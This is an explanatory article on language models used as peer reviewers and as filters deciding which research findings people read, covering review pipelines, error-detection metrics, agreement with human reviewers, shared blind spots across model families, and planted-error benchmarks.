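# Language models as reviewers that decide which findings people read

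## What it means for a language model to filter findings

In peer review, scientists examine one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Editors send a submitted paper to a few specialists, who look for errors, weigh the evidence and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write such reviews. A model reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and writes criticisms, a score or both, whether it works alone or inside a larger program.

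Researchers began testing the idea in 2023. The *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), lists two of the first studies, Liu and Shah's *ReviewerGPT?* and Liang and colleagues' *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, among the work that informed a review system for a large computer science conference. That system adds a model's comments to those of human reviewers. Letting the model decide whether a person reads a paper at all is a much larger step, and the pressure to take it comes mostly from the volume of papers.

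### More findings than readers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference received about 15,000 submissions for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026, though the larger number counts abstracts. According to *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, by the programme chairs Jenkins and Taylor (2026), authors went on to submit nearly 26,000 papers, and each got at least two human reviews, or some 50,000 in total. To produce them, AAAI recruited a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times as many as the year before. People did keep up, but Biswas and colleagues warn that such growth means more papers per reviewer, less time, and less experienced recruits. Their model reviewer covered 22,977 papers in under a day, at less than a dollar each.

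Hypotheses also queue for testing, before there is any paper to review. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues in *AI in Science* (2026) said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% of 637 respondents also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output. The survey drew on online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) ranks the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

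AI systems now also write papers themselves, by repeatedly drafting, criticizing and revising them. If the number of findings depends on computing power while the number of readers depends on recruitment, someone has to decide which findings will go unread, and using a model as the reviewer is a cheap way to do that.

### How a model reviews a paper

A paper usually arrives as a PDF, which fixes how a page looks but often doesn't record which marks form an equation or a table, so the first step is to convert it to text. In early tests, Biswas and colleagues found that the model misread mathematical notation and table structure when it had only the PDF. They ran every paper through olmOCR, a text-recognition program that writes equations as code and tables as plain text, and gave the model both versions. Some users of the finished reviews still complained of misread equations and tables. *Auditing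 AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve review systems, one of which, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, reads only the first 15 pages of a file and so can't catch errors on later pages.

The prompt is the written instruction to the model. The shortest that Zubeldia and colleagues tried was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the longest was 978 lines. With either prompt, a language model used on its own reads the paper and answers in a single pass. The AAAI system instead had OpenAI's GPT-5 review the paper in stages. GPT-5 first examined the paper's "story", meaning the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim. It then checked the presentation, the evaluations (datasets, baselines, statistics), the correctness of equations and proofs, and finally the significance of the work against published research.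 At each stage, it also had the results of the earlier ones.

GPT-5 could write and run Python code to test calculations in the evaluations and correctness stages, and it could search the web in the significance stage. But a model with access to a tool may not use it. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the ability to run scripts and fetch cited papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it read the PDF and replied without writing any scripts. With long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts on the astrophysics papers but still fetched none of the cited work. Their own system, Skepthical, makes fetching cited papers a required step. One model picks out statements that rely on a citation, the program downloads the cited papers it can find, and another model judges whether each paper supports the statement.

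The last step turns these findings into a review. At AAAI, the model wrote a draft, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Findings can be lost in this step. When Biswas and colleagues tested the system on papers with deliberate errors, the final review left out some errors that the significance stage had identified. The finished text is a list of separate criticisms, and researchers who compare reviews usually count each criticism of one aspect of the paper as one "review item".

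Some systems add a score. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe how they had three models grade each submission to the conference, which was for papers written mainly by AI. They first adjusted the models' instructions until the grades tracked those that human reviewers had given to older papers at another conference. GPT-5 was still the harshest of the three, with an average grade of 2.30 on a scale from 1 to 6, so a fixed pass mark would have been harder to reach with GPT-5 than with either of the others.

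### Advisers and filters

The same model review can be used in two different ways. In one, the model is an adviser, and its comments go to people who read the paper anyway. A human reviewer may still find an error the model misses, and someone with the paper at hand can dismiss a false objection. AAAI used its model this way for the 2026 conference, and the model gave no scores or recommendations. For 2027, AAAI describes the AI review as "non-decisional": people make all decisions, and the assigned reviewers see the model's text only after submitting their own.

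A model reviewer is a filter when its judgement decides whether a person reads a finding at all. A model that advises readers can become a filter without any change to the model or the prompt, if people start using its output differently. This can happen without anyone announcing it, for instance when a busy committee member reads the model's reviews and skips the paper.

*AISysRev* (2025) describes a tool in which language models can either advise on papers or filter them. It helps with systematic reviews, in which researchers collect every study on a question and must first sort through many titles and abstracts. In one view, a person goes through all the papers and sees several models' recommendations for each. The other view sorts the papers by the models' average estimate of how likely each is to belong in the review, for people who want to read only the top of the list.

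### Measuring a reviewer

How much a filter hides depends on how often it errs, and in which direction. Suppose that 100 papers arrive and 20 of them contain one serious error each. A model reviewer writes one criticism on each of 22 papers and none on the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flawed papers | 14 | 6 |
| 80 sound papers | 8 | 72 |

The **detection rate**, or recall, is the share of errors that the reviewer points out (14 of 20, or 70%). **Precision** is the share of its criticisms that are correct (14 of 22, or 64%). The **false-positive rate** is the share of sound papers that it flags (8 of 80, or 10%). None of these numbers means much alone, because a reviewer that objected to every paper would have a detection rate of 100% but be useless as a filter.

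Published studies often report only some of the relevant measures. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 mistakes and omissions into ten psychology papers to see whether a reviewer would find them. The best system found 71, a detection rate of 71%. Litvak did not check whether the rest of its 512 comments were right, so its precision is unknown.

Definitions of the false-positive rate also differ. Zubeldia and colleagues define it as the share of a reviewer's flags on papers without planted errors that a panel of models, helped by mechanical checks, judges clearly false. This is closer to one minus precision. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 astrophysics papers, and three of the flags (2.8%) were judged clearly false. Those three flags fell on between one and three papers, so between 7% and 20% of the papers drew a false objection. The share of papers matters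 more for a filter, because one false objection may be enough to get a sound paper rejected.

Skepthical raised about seven flags per paper on ordinary preprints, and the panel found few of them clearly false. If a single criticism were enough to hold a paper back, almost no papers would get through. A filter therefore needs a threshold based on the number of criticisms, their severity, or the paper's score. A stricter threshold stops more flawed papers but also more sound ones.

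### Three rules for what people read

After the threshold is set, someone still has to decide which pile goes to human readers. Three rules for deciding this give very different results for the 100 papers in the table.

**People read only what the model flags as suspect.** They open 22 papers, find that eight of the objections are mistaken, and clear those papers. Under this rule, false alarms take up readers' time but do no lasting damage. The six flawed papers that the model did not flag go forward with the 72 sound ones, without anyone reading them.

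AAAI used one language model to filter reviews written by another. OpenAI's o4-mini searched GPT-5's reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, details that revealed an author's identity, and signs of problems in the papers. Biswas and colleagues then inspected every review it flagged and found several papers that broke the anonymity rules. Their inspection did not cover the other reviews, so it could not catch problems that o4-mini had missed in them.

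**People read only what the model passes.** Now they open the other 78 papers. Six of these are flawed, and a careful reader may notice. Nobody reads the 22 papers the model flagged, so nobody can tell the eight sound ones from the 14 flawed ones, and a valuable result may go unread.

The Agents4Science conference sent human experts the 79 of its 253 complete submissions that had an average score of at least 4.0, and accepted 48, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). The 48 acceptances give some idea of how good those 79 papers were, but we can't tell from them how many of the other 174 the experts would have liked. *Change the Funnel* proposes a filter that would reject papers before people read them, with a pass rate initially set at 80%. The filter is optional because some conferences do not allow an AI to reject papers.

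*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. An AI system screened candidate material, and human experts evaluated what passed. The project found answers to 13 problems, of which five were apparently new and eight were already in the literature. This count leaves out any correct solutions that the AI system rejected.

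**People read only what the model ranks highest.** Suppose 100 papers arrive in a week, 80 of them sound, and people have time to read ten. Even if the ranking is perfect, at least 70 sound papers go unread, and whether a paper gets read depends on what else arrived that week. If submissions double and reading time stays the same, the share that people read falls from 10% to 5% with no change in the model. If the model wrongly ranks an important finding eleventh, the mistake stays hidden because the paper goes unread, just like a dull one ranked ninetieth. A flawed paper that the model overrates does reach a reader, but it takes another paper's place.

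Ranking also requires more than finding errors, because a paper can be free of mistakes and still not be worth reading. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty and significance out of their tests because these are much harder to quantify and generally lack a clear right answer. A high error-detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can rank sound papers correctly.

Under any of these rules, the mistakes end up among the findings that nobody reads. People can estimate their number directly by reading a random sample of those findings. *Change the Funnel* provides for an audit sample and would use it to adjust the pass rate.

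### Blind spots that models share

Adding a second reviewer can help when the first is fallible, but how much it helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. **Error correlation** is the extent to which two models go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. A **model family** is a group of models from one developer or built on one base model, which share training data and methods. GPT-5 and o4-mini, the writer and the checker at AAAI, both come from OpenAI. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately used two families in Skepthical, where one of Google's Gemini models copies out a paper's equations and Anthropic's Claude checks the copy. They reasoned that models from two developers are less likely to misread the same sign or exponent.

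Filtering by a language model matters most when a model or system, called the generator, also produced the finding under review. A **shared blind spot** is a kind of error that the generator makes and the reviewers of its work do not catch. Litvak's benchmark suggests what one could look like. Seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statement that a study reported all its measures and exclusions. If a generator tended to leave out the same statement, all of those systems would miss the gap in its papers.

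The effect of an error that model reviewers miss depends on which papers people read. If people read the papers the model passes, they may notice the error themselves. If they read only the papers it flags, the paper goes forward unread, and adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot doesn't help. Generators that revise their drafts in response to model criticism could make this worse, because such revision removes the errors a model reviewer can detect and leaves the rest. A filter from the same family may then find little to flag in a paper that is still wrong.

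## How far model reviews agree with human reviews

### Two committees, one paper

Most tests of model reviewers compare a model's review of a paper with people's reviews of the same paper. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how far people agree with each other. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has measured this twice, first in 2014, when its programme chairs gave about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) estimates that a second run of the conference would have rejected 49.5% of the papers that got in.

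Later chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Committees that reject most papers agree on many of them by chance. These two accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, and if both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, much as in 2014, compared with the 77% expected from random decisions.

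Some of these papers were borderline, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues treated borderline decisions as agreement, the rate of disagreement fell from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions. The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

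A model that made the same decision as one committee on 77% of papers would therefore do as well as a second committee of experts. Human decisions are an even weaker standard for a filter that sends readers only the top few papers, because people hardly agree on which papers those are.

### Whether models raise the same points

Decisions also don't show the reasons behind them, so many researchers compare the criticisms in the reviews. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison in *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers*. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, review 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another machine learning conference. A language model then reduced each review to a list of points and matched the points that stated the same concern.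 The "hit rate" is the share of GPT-4's points that one human reviewer also made. If GPT-4 raises three points and the reviewer made two of them, the hit rate is 67%.

On the Nature papers, the hit rate was 30.85% between GPT-4 and a human reviewer and 28.58% between two human reviewers. At ICLR, the figures were 39.23% and 35.25%. Four people who compared reviews of 400 Nature papers by hand got slightly lower rates, 28% between GPT-4 and a human and 25% between two humans.

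GPT-4's criticisms were specific to the paper it was reviewing. When Liang and colleagues replaced its review of a paper with its review of a different paper from the same journal and category, the share of its points that at least one human reviewer had made fell from 57.55% to 1.13%. GPT-4 was also more likely to make the more obvious points, meaning those that several human reviewers had made or that came early in a human review.

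The same study gave 308 researchers a GPT-4 review of their own paper. Of these, 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found it more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers. The researchers had volunteered, so the sample may have favoured people who like such tools. They also rated the model's advice on their own work rather than its ability to decide which findings other people read.

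GPT-4 is long out of date. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes a more thorough comparison, using three models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. It covers 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals, all with public original manuscripts and human reviews. Each model could open the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. It could raise up to five items per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 items.

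Kim and colleagues counted two items as similar only if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, both items are about the same figure, but they don't count as similar. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set and then compared 65,704 pairs of items. The researchers corrected the totals for the model's known error rates.

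A single model raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's items, and another human reviewer raised 25.8%. By this measure, as in 2024, a model agrees with a human reviewer about as much as another human does. The models picked out the same parts of the paper as a human reviewer much more often than another human did (64.2% against 43.8%), but frequently made different points about them. Three models together covered 83.0% of the places that a human reviewer criticized but only 46.3% of the criticisms.

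Conversely, 26% of the models' items had no counterpart in any human review. Experts judged 81.8% of these items correct, close to the 84.4% for items that people had also raised, though they rated somewhat fewer of them as highly significant. A study that treated human reviews as the correct answers would have counted all these items as mistakes.

### How good the criticisms are

Most earlier comparisons could not make that last check because nobody had assessed the criticisms one by one. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, matched to the papers by subfield, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 review items on three criteria. An item is *correct* if its main point is true of the paper and clearly stated. Correct items get a *significance* score from 0 to 2, where 1 covers things like typos and 2 means that fixing the problem would really improve the paper. Items that score at least 1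 are then rated on whether the *evidence* supports them. An item is "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 and has sufficient evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
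| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models made more errors than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct points were more important. GPT-5.2 scored higher than that reviewer on the combined measure, and the other two models' scores did not differ significantly from the reviewer's. When the scientists compared whole reviews instead of single items, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers.

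The models' advantage depends on the significance score, which is the least reliable of the three ratings. Where two scientists rated the same items, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9%. The limit of five items could also have helped the models, since they had to pick their most important points, while the human reviews included minor remarks. A later test suggests this effect is small. With GPT-5.4 and a limit of 15 items, the share of fully positive items rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. However, a model rated the items in that test, and it was lenient towards other models' criticisms.

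The correctness column is more worrying for a filter. Nearly 14% of GPT-5.2's items were wrong or unclear. A model review contained about four items, so if the wrong or unclear items were spread randomly across reviews, around 45% of papers would get at least one.

Editors at the medical publisher BMJ are running a similar comparison on papers submitted to its journals. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report preliminary results in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*. One experienced editor rated 25 reviews by five models and ten by people, all of the same five submissions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.70 for people. They also scored higher for comments on writing and presentation (3.72 against 1.80) and for constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). Five submissions and one rater provide limited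 evidence, but the full study will cover 200 submissions to four journals, and the researchers plan to add a second editor. The editor also rated each review as a whole, so a well-written review containing a false objection could still score well.

### Where the models go wrong

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study also left comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the model reviews. The researchers sorted these into 16 recurring types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper lacked the detail outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the detail was missing but called the objection irrelevant, because CERN experiments keep such material internal and nobody expects authors to release it. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's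 scope.

In 37 cases a model wrote that something was missing from a paper that contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The manuscript included the correction, with an equation and several lines of explanation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to long inputs. When the paper, supplements and code no longer fit into the model's working memory, the program summarizes what it has read and loses details. The next most common complaints about the models were that the three repeated each other (28) and that their reviews were vague or wordy (24).

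If a filter acted on such objections, it would probably do the most harm to papers that follow unusual conventions or put important material in a long supplement.

The experts also praised the models, mostly for tedious work. They praised checks of statistics and methods in 45 comments and inspection of the submitted code in 28. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a physics paper with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the researchers had run. None of the other reviewers had checked this. The expert who rated the item admitted that they don't regularly check this either, because it takes too long.

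### A model that filters criticisms

Kim and colleagues also tested a filter directly, although it filtered criticisms instead of papers. GPT-5.4 acted as a "meta-reviewer" that read every review item and removed those it did not consider fully positive. The researchers then used the expert ratings to check what it had removed. They ran this test on 53 papers with different mixes of human and model reviewers. The figures are averages per paper. A "useful and distinct" item is one that experts rated fully positive and that no other reviewer on the panel had raised.

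| Panel | Items that were not fully positive, before → after | Useful and distinct items, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 14.6 → 5.3 | 3.9 → 1.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 model | 11.5 → 4.7 | 3.9 → 2.2 |
| 1 human, 2 models | 8.4 → 4.1 | 3.5 → 2.1 |
| 3 models | 5.2 → 3.5 | 1.8 → 1.2 |

With three human reviewers, the filter removed nearly two thirds of the weaker items, but also half of the useful points that only one reviewer had noticed. With three model reviewers, an editor would have to read about 2.9 weaker items for every useful and distinct one, both before and after filtering.

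The filter also discarded a larger share of human items than of model items. The totals imply that it discarded about 42% of the fully positive items from human panels and 21% of those from model panels. It removed 64% of the weaker human items and 33% of the weaker model items. The researchers found the same pattern in its mistakes. People wrote 29 of the 41 correct items that the meta-reviewer called incorrect, while models wrote 10 of the 13 incorrect items that it accepted.

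Style seems to explain part of this. One human reviewer complained that several figures were "not referred to in the main text". The meta-reviewer rejected this complaint because the text cites every figure, but both experts accepted it because the reviewer meant that the paper never discusses what those figures show. The meta-reviewer tended to accept claims that named a technical concept or a piece of code, even when they were wrong. A filter for papers that behaves the same way could favor a polished paper with a serious flaw over a rough but valuable one.

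### Scores and emphasis

A filter often needs a score as well as a list of criticisms. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The submissions were matched by topic and split equally among papers accepted for talks, papers accepted as posters and rejected papers. The models used the conference's scale, on which 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

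| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none of their scores separated papers accepted as talks from those accepted as posters. The human scores did, though the comparison favors the human reviewers because their scores had helped decide which papers got a talk. The NeurIPS committees agreed poorly on their best papers, so selection for a talk may depend partly on luck, which would help explain why the models failed to predict it.

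The coarse scores are still a practical problem. The scale has six values and no model used the lowest or the highest, so the 300 papers fell into at most four groups. A reader with time for only the top 10% would find far more papers than that tied near the top. As at Agents4Science, the same pass mark is also easier to reach with some models than with others. At least half of the rejected papers would reach a pass mark of 6 if Gemini graded them, while GPT-5.4 and Claude gave the typical rejected paper a 4.

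Even the difference the models found between accepted and rejected papers may be overstated. ICLR publishes the final version of an accepted paper, revised in response to its reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez deleted the decision from the files, but if these were the final versions, the models read accepted papers after their authors had fixed some of the problems.

In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 676 papers, all rejected from ICLR between 2021 and 2024. (The final version is titled *Mind the Blind Spots*.) They took each paper's main strengths and weaknesses from the summary a senior reviewer wrote to justify the rejection. They labelled every point by what it was about, such as the method or the experiments, and by the quality it judged, such as validity, clarity or novelty. Eight models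 reviewed the same papers, and the researchers compared the labels for the models' points with those for the senior reviewers' points.

Shin and colleagues found low agreement between model and human reviews. They measured it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best model reached 0.37, even though a match required only the same kind of criticism, not the same content. Agreement was weakest on novelty. Three of the models they examined more closely reached an F1 of 0.95 for criticisms of a paper's validity, but for criticisms of its novelty two of them reached 0.12 and the third 0.01. The models often praised papers for being new and hardly ever objected that they weren't. That makes sense for a reviewer who has only the paper, because the paper will explain why its idea is new, while any evidence that it isn't will be in other papers.

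The models were also far too generous. ICLR had rejected all of these papers, but GPT-4o, the strictest model, would have rejected only 28%, and Llama-70B less than 1%. This seems to have changed. By 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers the same median score as human reviewers did, and both human and model reviews commonly criticized limited novelty. The newer models' reviews more often criticized missing comparisons with baselines, meaning established methods, while human reviews more often criticized the cost of computing. Neither group is obviously right, but using a model as a filter applies the model's emphasis to every paper.

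### Reviews that repeat each other

A panel of human reviewers is useful largely because its members notice different things. Kim and colleagues compared each item in one review with each item in another review of the same paper, and counted the pairs that made the same criticism. About 21% of pairs matched when the reviews came from two models, 5% when they came from a model and a person, and about 3% when they came from two people.

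Part of the gap between 21% and 3% comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers list four points each and share two, 2 of 16 pairs match, or 12.5%. If they list nine each and share two, 2 of 81 pairs match, or 2.5%. Counting distinct points avoids this problem, and it also shows that the models repeat each other more than the human reviewers do. Three human reviewers produced 25.8 items per paper, of which 11.5 had no counterpart elsewhere on the panel. Three models produced 12.7 items per paper, of which 3.1 had no counterpart.

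The models in that experiment worked alone, but many people use models to help write reviews that are counted as human, which may be making human reviews more alike. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, extracted the criticisms from nearly 300,000 ICLR reviews and measured overlap as the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list. This overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. From 2020 to 2025 it stayed between about 9% and 11%, although those figures come from a later stage of the review process.

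The overlap between reviews nearly doubled, but the number of distinct problems they raised fell only slightly, because most criticisms still appear in only one review. Three reviews of a paper contained an average of 19.0 distinct problems in 2027, down from 19.9. The third reviewer added an average of 5.46 problems that the first two hadn't raised, down from 6.12.

To see whether language models were involved, Gusev ran a detector for machine-written text, which flagged 44.6% of reviews in 2026 and 62.7% in 2027. Two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording could make criticisms easier to match, so he had a model rewrite old human reviews without changing their points. This raised the measured overlap by less than one percentage point. In reviews from before ChatGPT, high detector scores weren't associated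 with more overlap, which suggests that the detector wasn't just picking out people who make common complaints.

Still, this doesn't prove that models caused the rise. Overlap between unflagged reviews also grew, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The detector can't distinguish model-written reviews from model-polished ones, and a second detector flagged about 17% of reviews in both years. The amount of overlap also depends on which language model does the matching, though it increased with all four that Gusev tried.

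If models did help write the human reviews, the human standard is changing. A model reviewer could come to agree with those reviews more closely without getting any better, just because more of them contain text from a similar model.

### Why agreement is the wrong measure for a filter

Measures of overlap between model and human reviews cover only the criticisms that reviewers made, so they miss any error that neither the model nor the human reviewers mention. Reviewers can also agree on a false objection. The expert ratings in Kim and colleagues' study address false objections but not missed errors, because the scientists rated the criticisms they were given and did not list everything wrong with each paper. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which errors a paper contains, as researchers do when they plant the errors themselves.

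When a model advises authors, the average quality of its comments is a sensible measure, because every correct and important comment helps the author and a repeated one takes a minute to read. But a filter that lets papers through unless a model objects fails when every reviewer misses the flaw, so it also matters whether the reviewers miss the same flaws. If three models each catch the same 60% of serious flaws, 40% get through, and the second and third models add nothing. Three worse reviewers that each catch 40%, independently of one another, would together miss only 0.6³, or about 22%.

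In Kim and colleagues' study, one model raised 36.3% of the human criticisms that experts had rated fully positive, and so missed 63.7%. If the three models had each missed that share independently, all three would have missed about 26% of the criticisms (0.637³). If they had all missed the same ones, the figure would have been 63.7%. It was actually 41%, so adding models to a panel helps less than their individual scores suggest. Some criticisms may be hard for anyone to find, which would limit the value of extra human reviewers too.

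More varied reviewers also make different false objections, so if one objection is enough to hold a paper back, a varied panel will stop more sound papers. Requiring two or three reviewers to agree works well when their mistakes are unrelated, but badly when the models lack the same knowledge. Three models that don't know what physicists at CERN normally publish could all make the same irrelevant complaint, and their agreement would wrongly count as confirmation.

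## Experiments that plant errors in papers

To plant an error, researchers take a presumably sound paper and make a sentence, number or equation wrong. They then give the altered paper to a language model to review. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the review identifies the error.

### One error from start to finish

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example, using a paper about cheating in peer review. Reviewers at large conferences bid for the papers they would like to review, and colluding reviewers can use their bids to get assigned one another's papers. According to that paper, a ring of colluders can get up to 30% of its members' papers this way without being detected.

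This claim depends on how much a reviewer's bid counts. The paper simulates a conference that gives each reviewer a score for each submission and assigns submissions to maximize the total score. The score depends on T, which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the submission's text resembles the reviewer's own work. In the original paper, the score is ½T if the reviewer doesn't bid on the submission and T if they do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planted an error by changing the score with a bid from T to ½T + 0.1.

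Under the original rule, a colluder with a T of 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, can bid to raise their score from 0.26 to 0.52. That beats every reviewer who didn't bid, because their scores can't exceed 0.5. Under the altered rule, a bid raises the colluder's score only to 0.36, and any reviewer with a T above 0.72 beats that without bidding. Bids now matter too little for the method to support the 30% figure. But the formula still looks plausible, so a reviewer has to work out what it implies to notice the error.

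Xi and colleagues gave the altered PDF to five models and told them to list up to ten passages containing errors, the most serious first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had planted the error, listed four passages and missed it. Grok 4, from xAI, listed seven, and the sixth was the sentence with the altered formula.

A program compares each passage in these lists with the erroneous one by counting the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The similarity is 1 − (word changes ÷ length of the longer passage), and a score above 0.5 counts as a find. Grok's sentence scored 0.62. A language model also checked the match and rejected it, but a passage counts as a find if either check accepts it, so Grok got credit without having to explain what was wrong. The automatic verdict matched the human one in 246 of 253 cases where two annotators agreed with each other.

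Other studies are stricter. Biswas and colleagues count an error as caught only if the judge can quote the words in the review that name that specific error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) requires both a matching passage and an explanation that identifies the same mistake.

### How many planted errors reviewers catch

Xi and colleagues deliberately made their planted errors hard to find. They took 623 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 write errors that would undermine each paper's main claims. Each model then tried to find its own errors, and the researchers discarded the ones it found. This and some other checks left 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's. The researchers selected 713 of these for the test. Of the models tested, GPT-5 found the most errors (39.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the fewest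 (19.8%). Since each error had already escaped one model, we can't infer much from these rates about how many ordinary errors the models would catch.

GPT-5's detection rate also depends on someone reading up to ten passages that it lists per paper. The first passage it listed contained the planted error 9.0% of the time, so a filter that acted only on the most serious criticism would have missed about nine in ten of these errors.

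Litvak's first set of errors for the psychology benchmark was so easy to find that the results didn't distinguish between the models, and making the errors harder took several rounds. A detection rate therefore depends on the errors as much as on the reviewer.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested models on 145 planted errors, each of which contradicted evidence still in the paper. For example, an abstract might give a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still give 2.25. Two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught only 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review.

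Alharbi also had the two models score 165 unaltered conference submissions. Their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including a group that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average. One of the models then acted as editor, reading each paper and both reviews. Its decisions agreed with the conference's 60.6% of the time, as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. Either method would probably have accepted almost every paper.

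Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. They tested three review programs and a single prompt, with six language models. The best combination, the open-source program OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors.

| Study | Newest models tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL (early 2025) | 12% | 22% |
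| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 20% | 39% |
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 (2025) | 43% | 64% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | 12% | 72% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 (tested June 2026) | 30% | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | 1% | 81% |

OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1% of the planted errors. Another small model built for reviewing found less than 3%. Training a model to write like a human reviewer apparently doesn't teach it to check a paper for errors.

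### Why the prompt matters so much

In Alharbi's experiment, two models found 12% of the errors in an ordinary review and 22% after a one-sentence instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the claims about figures against the images. So the models could find some of these errors but did not check for them in an ordinary review.

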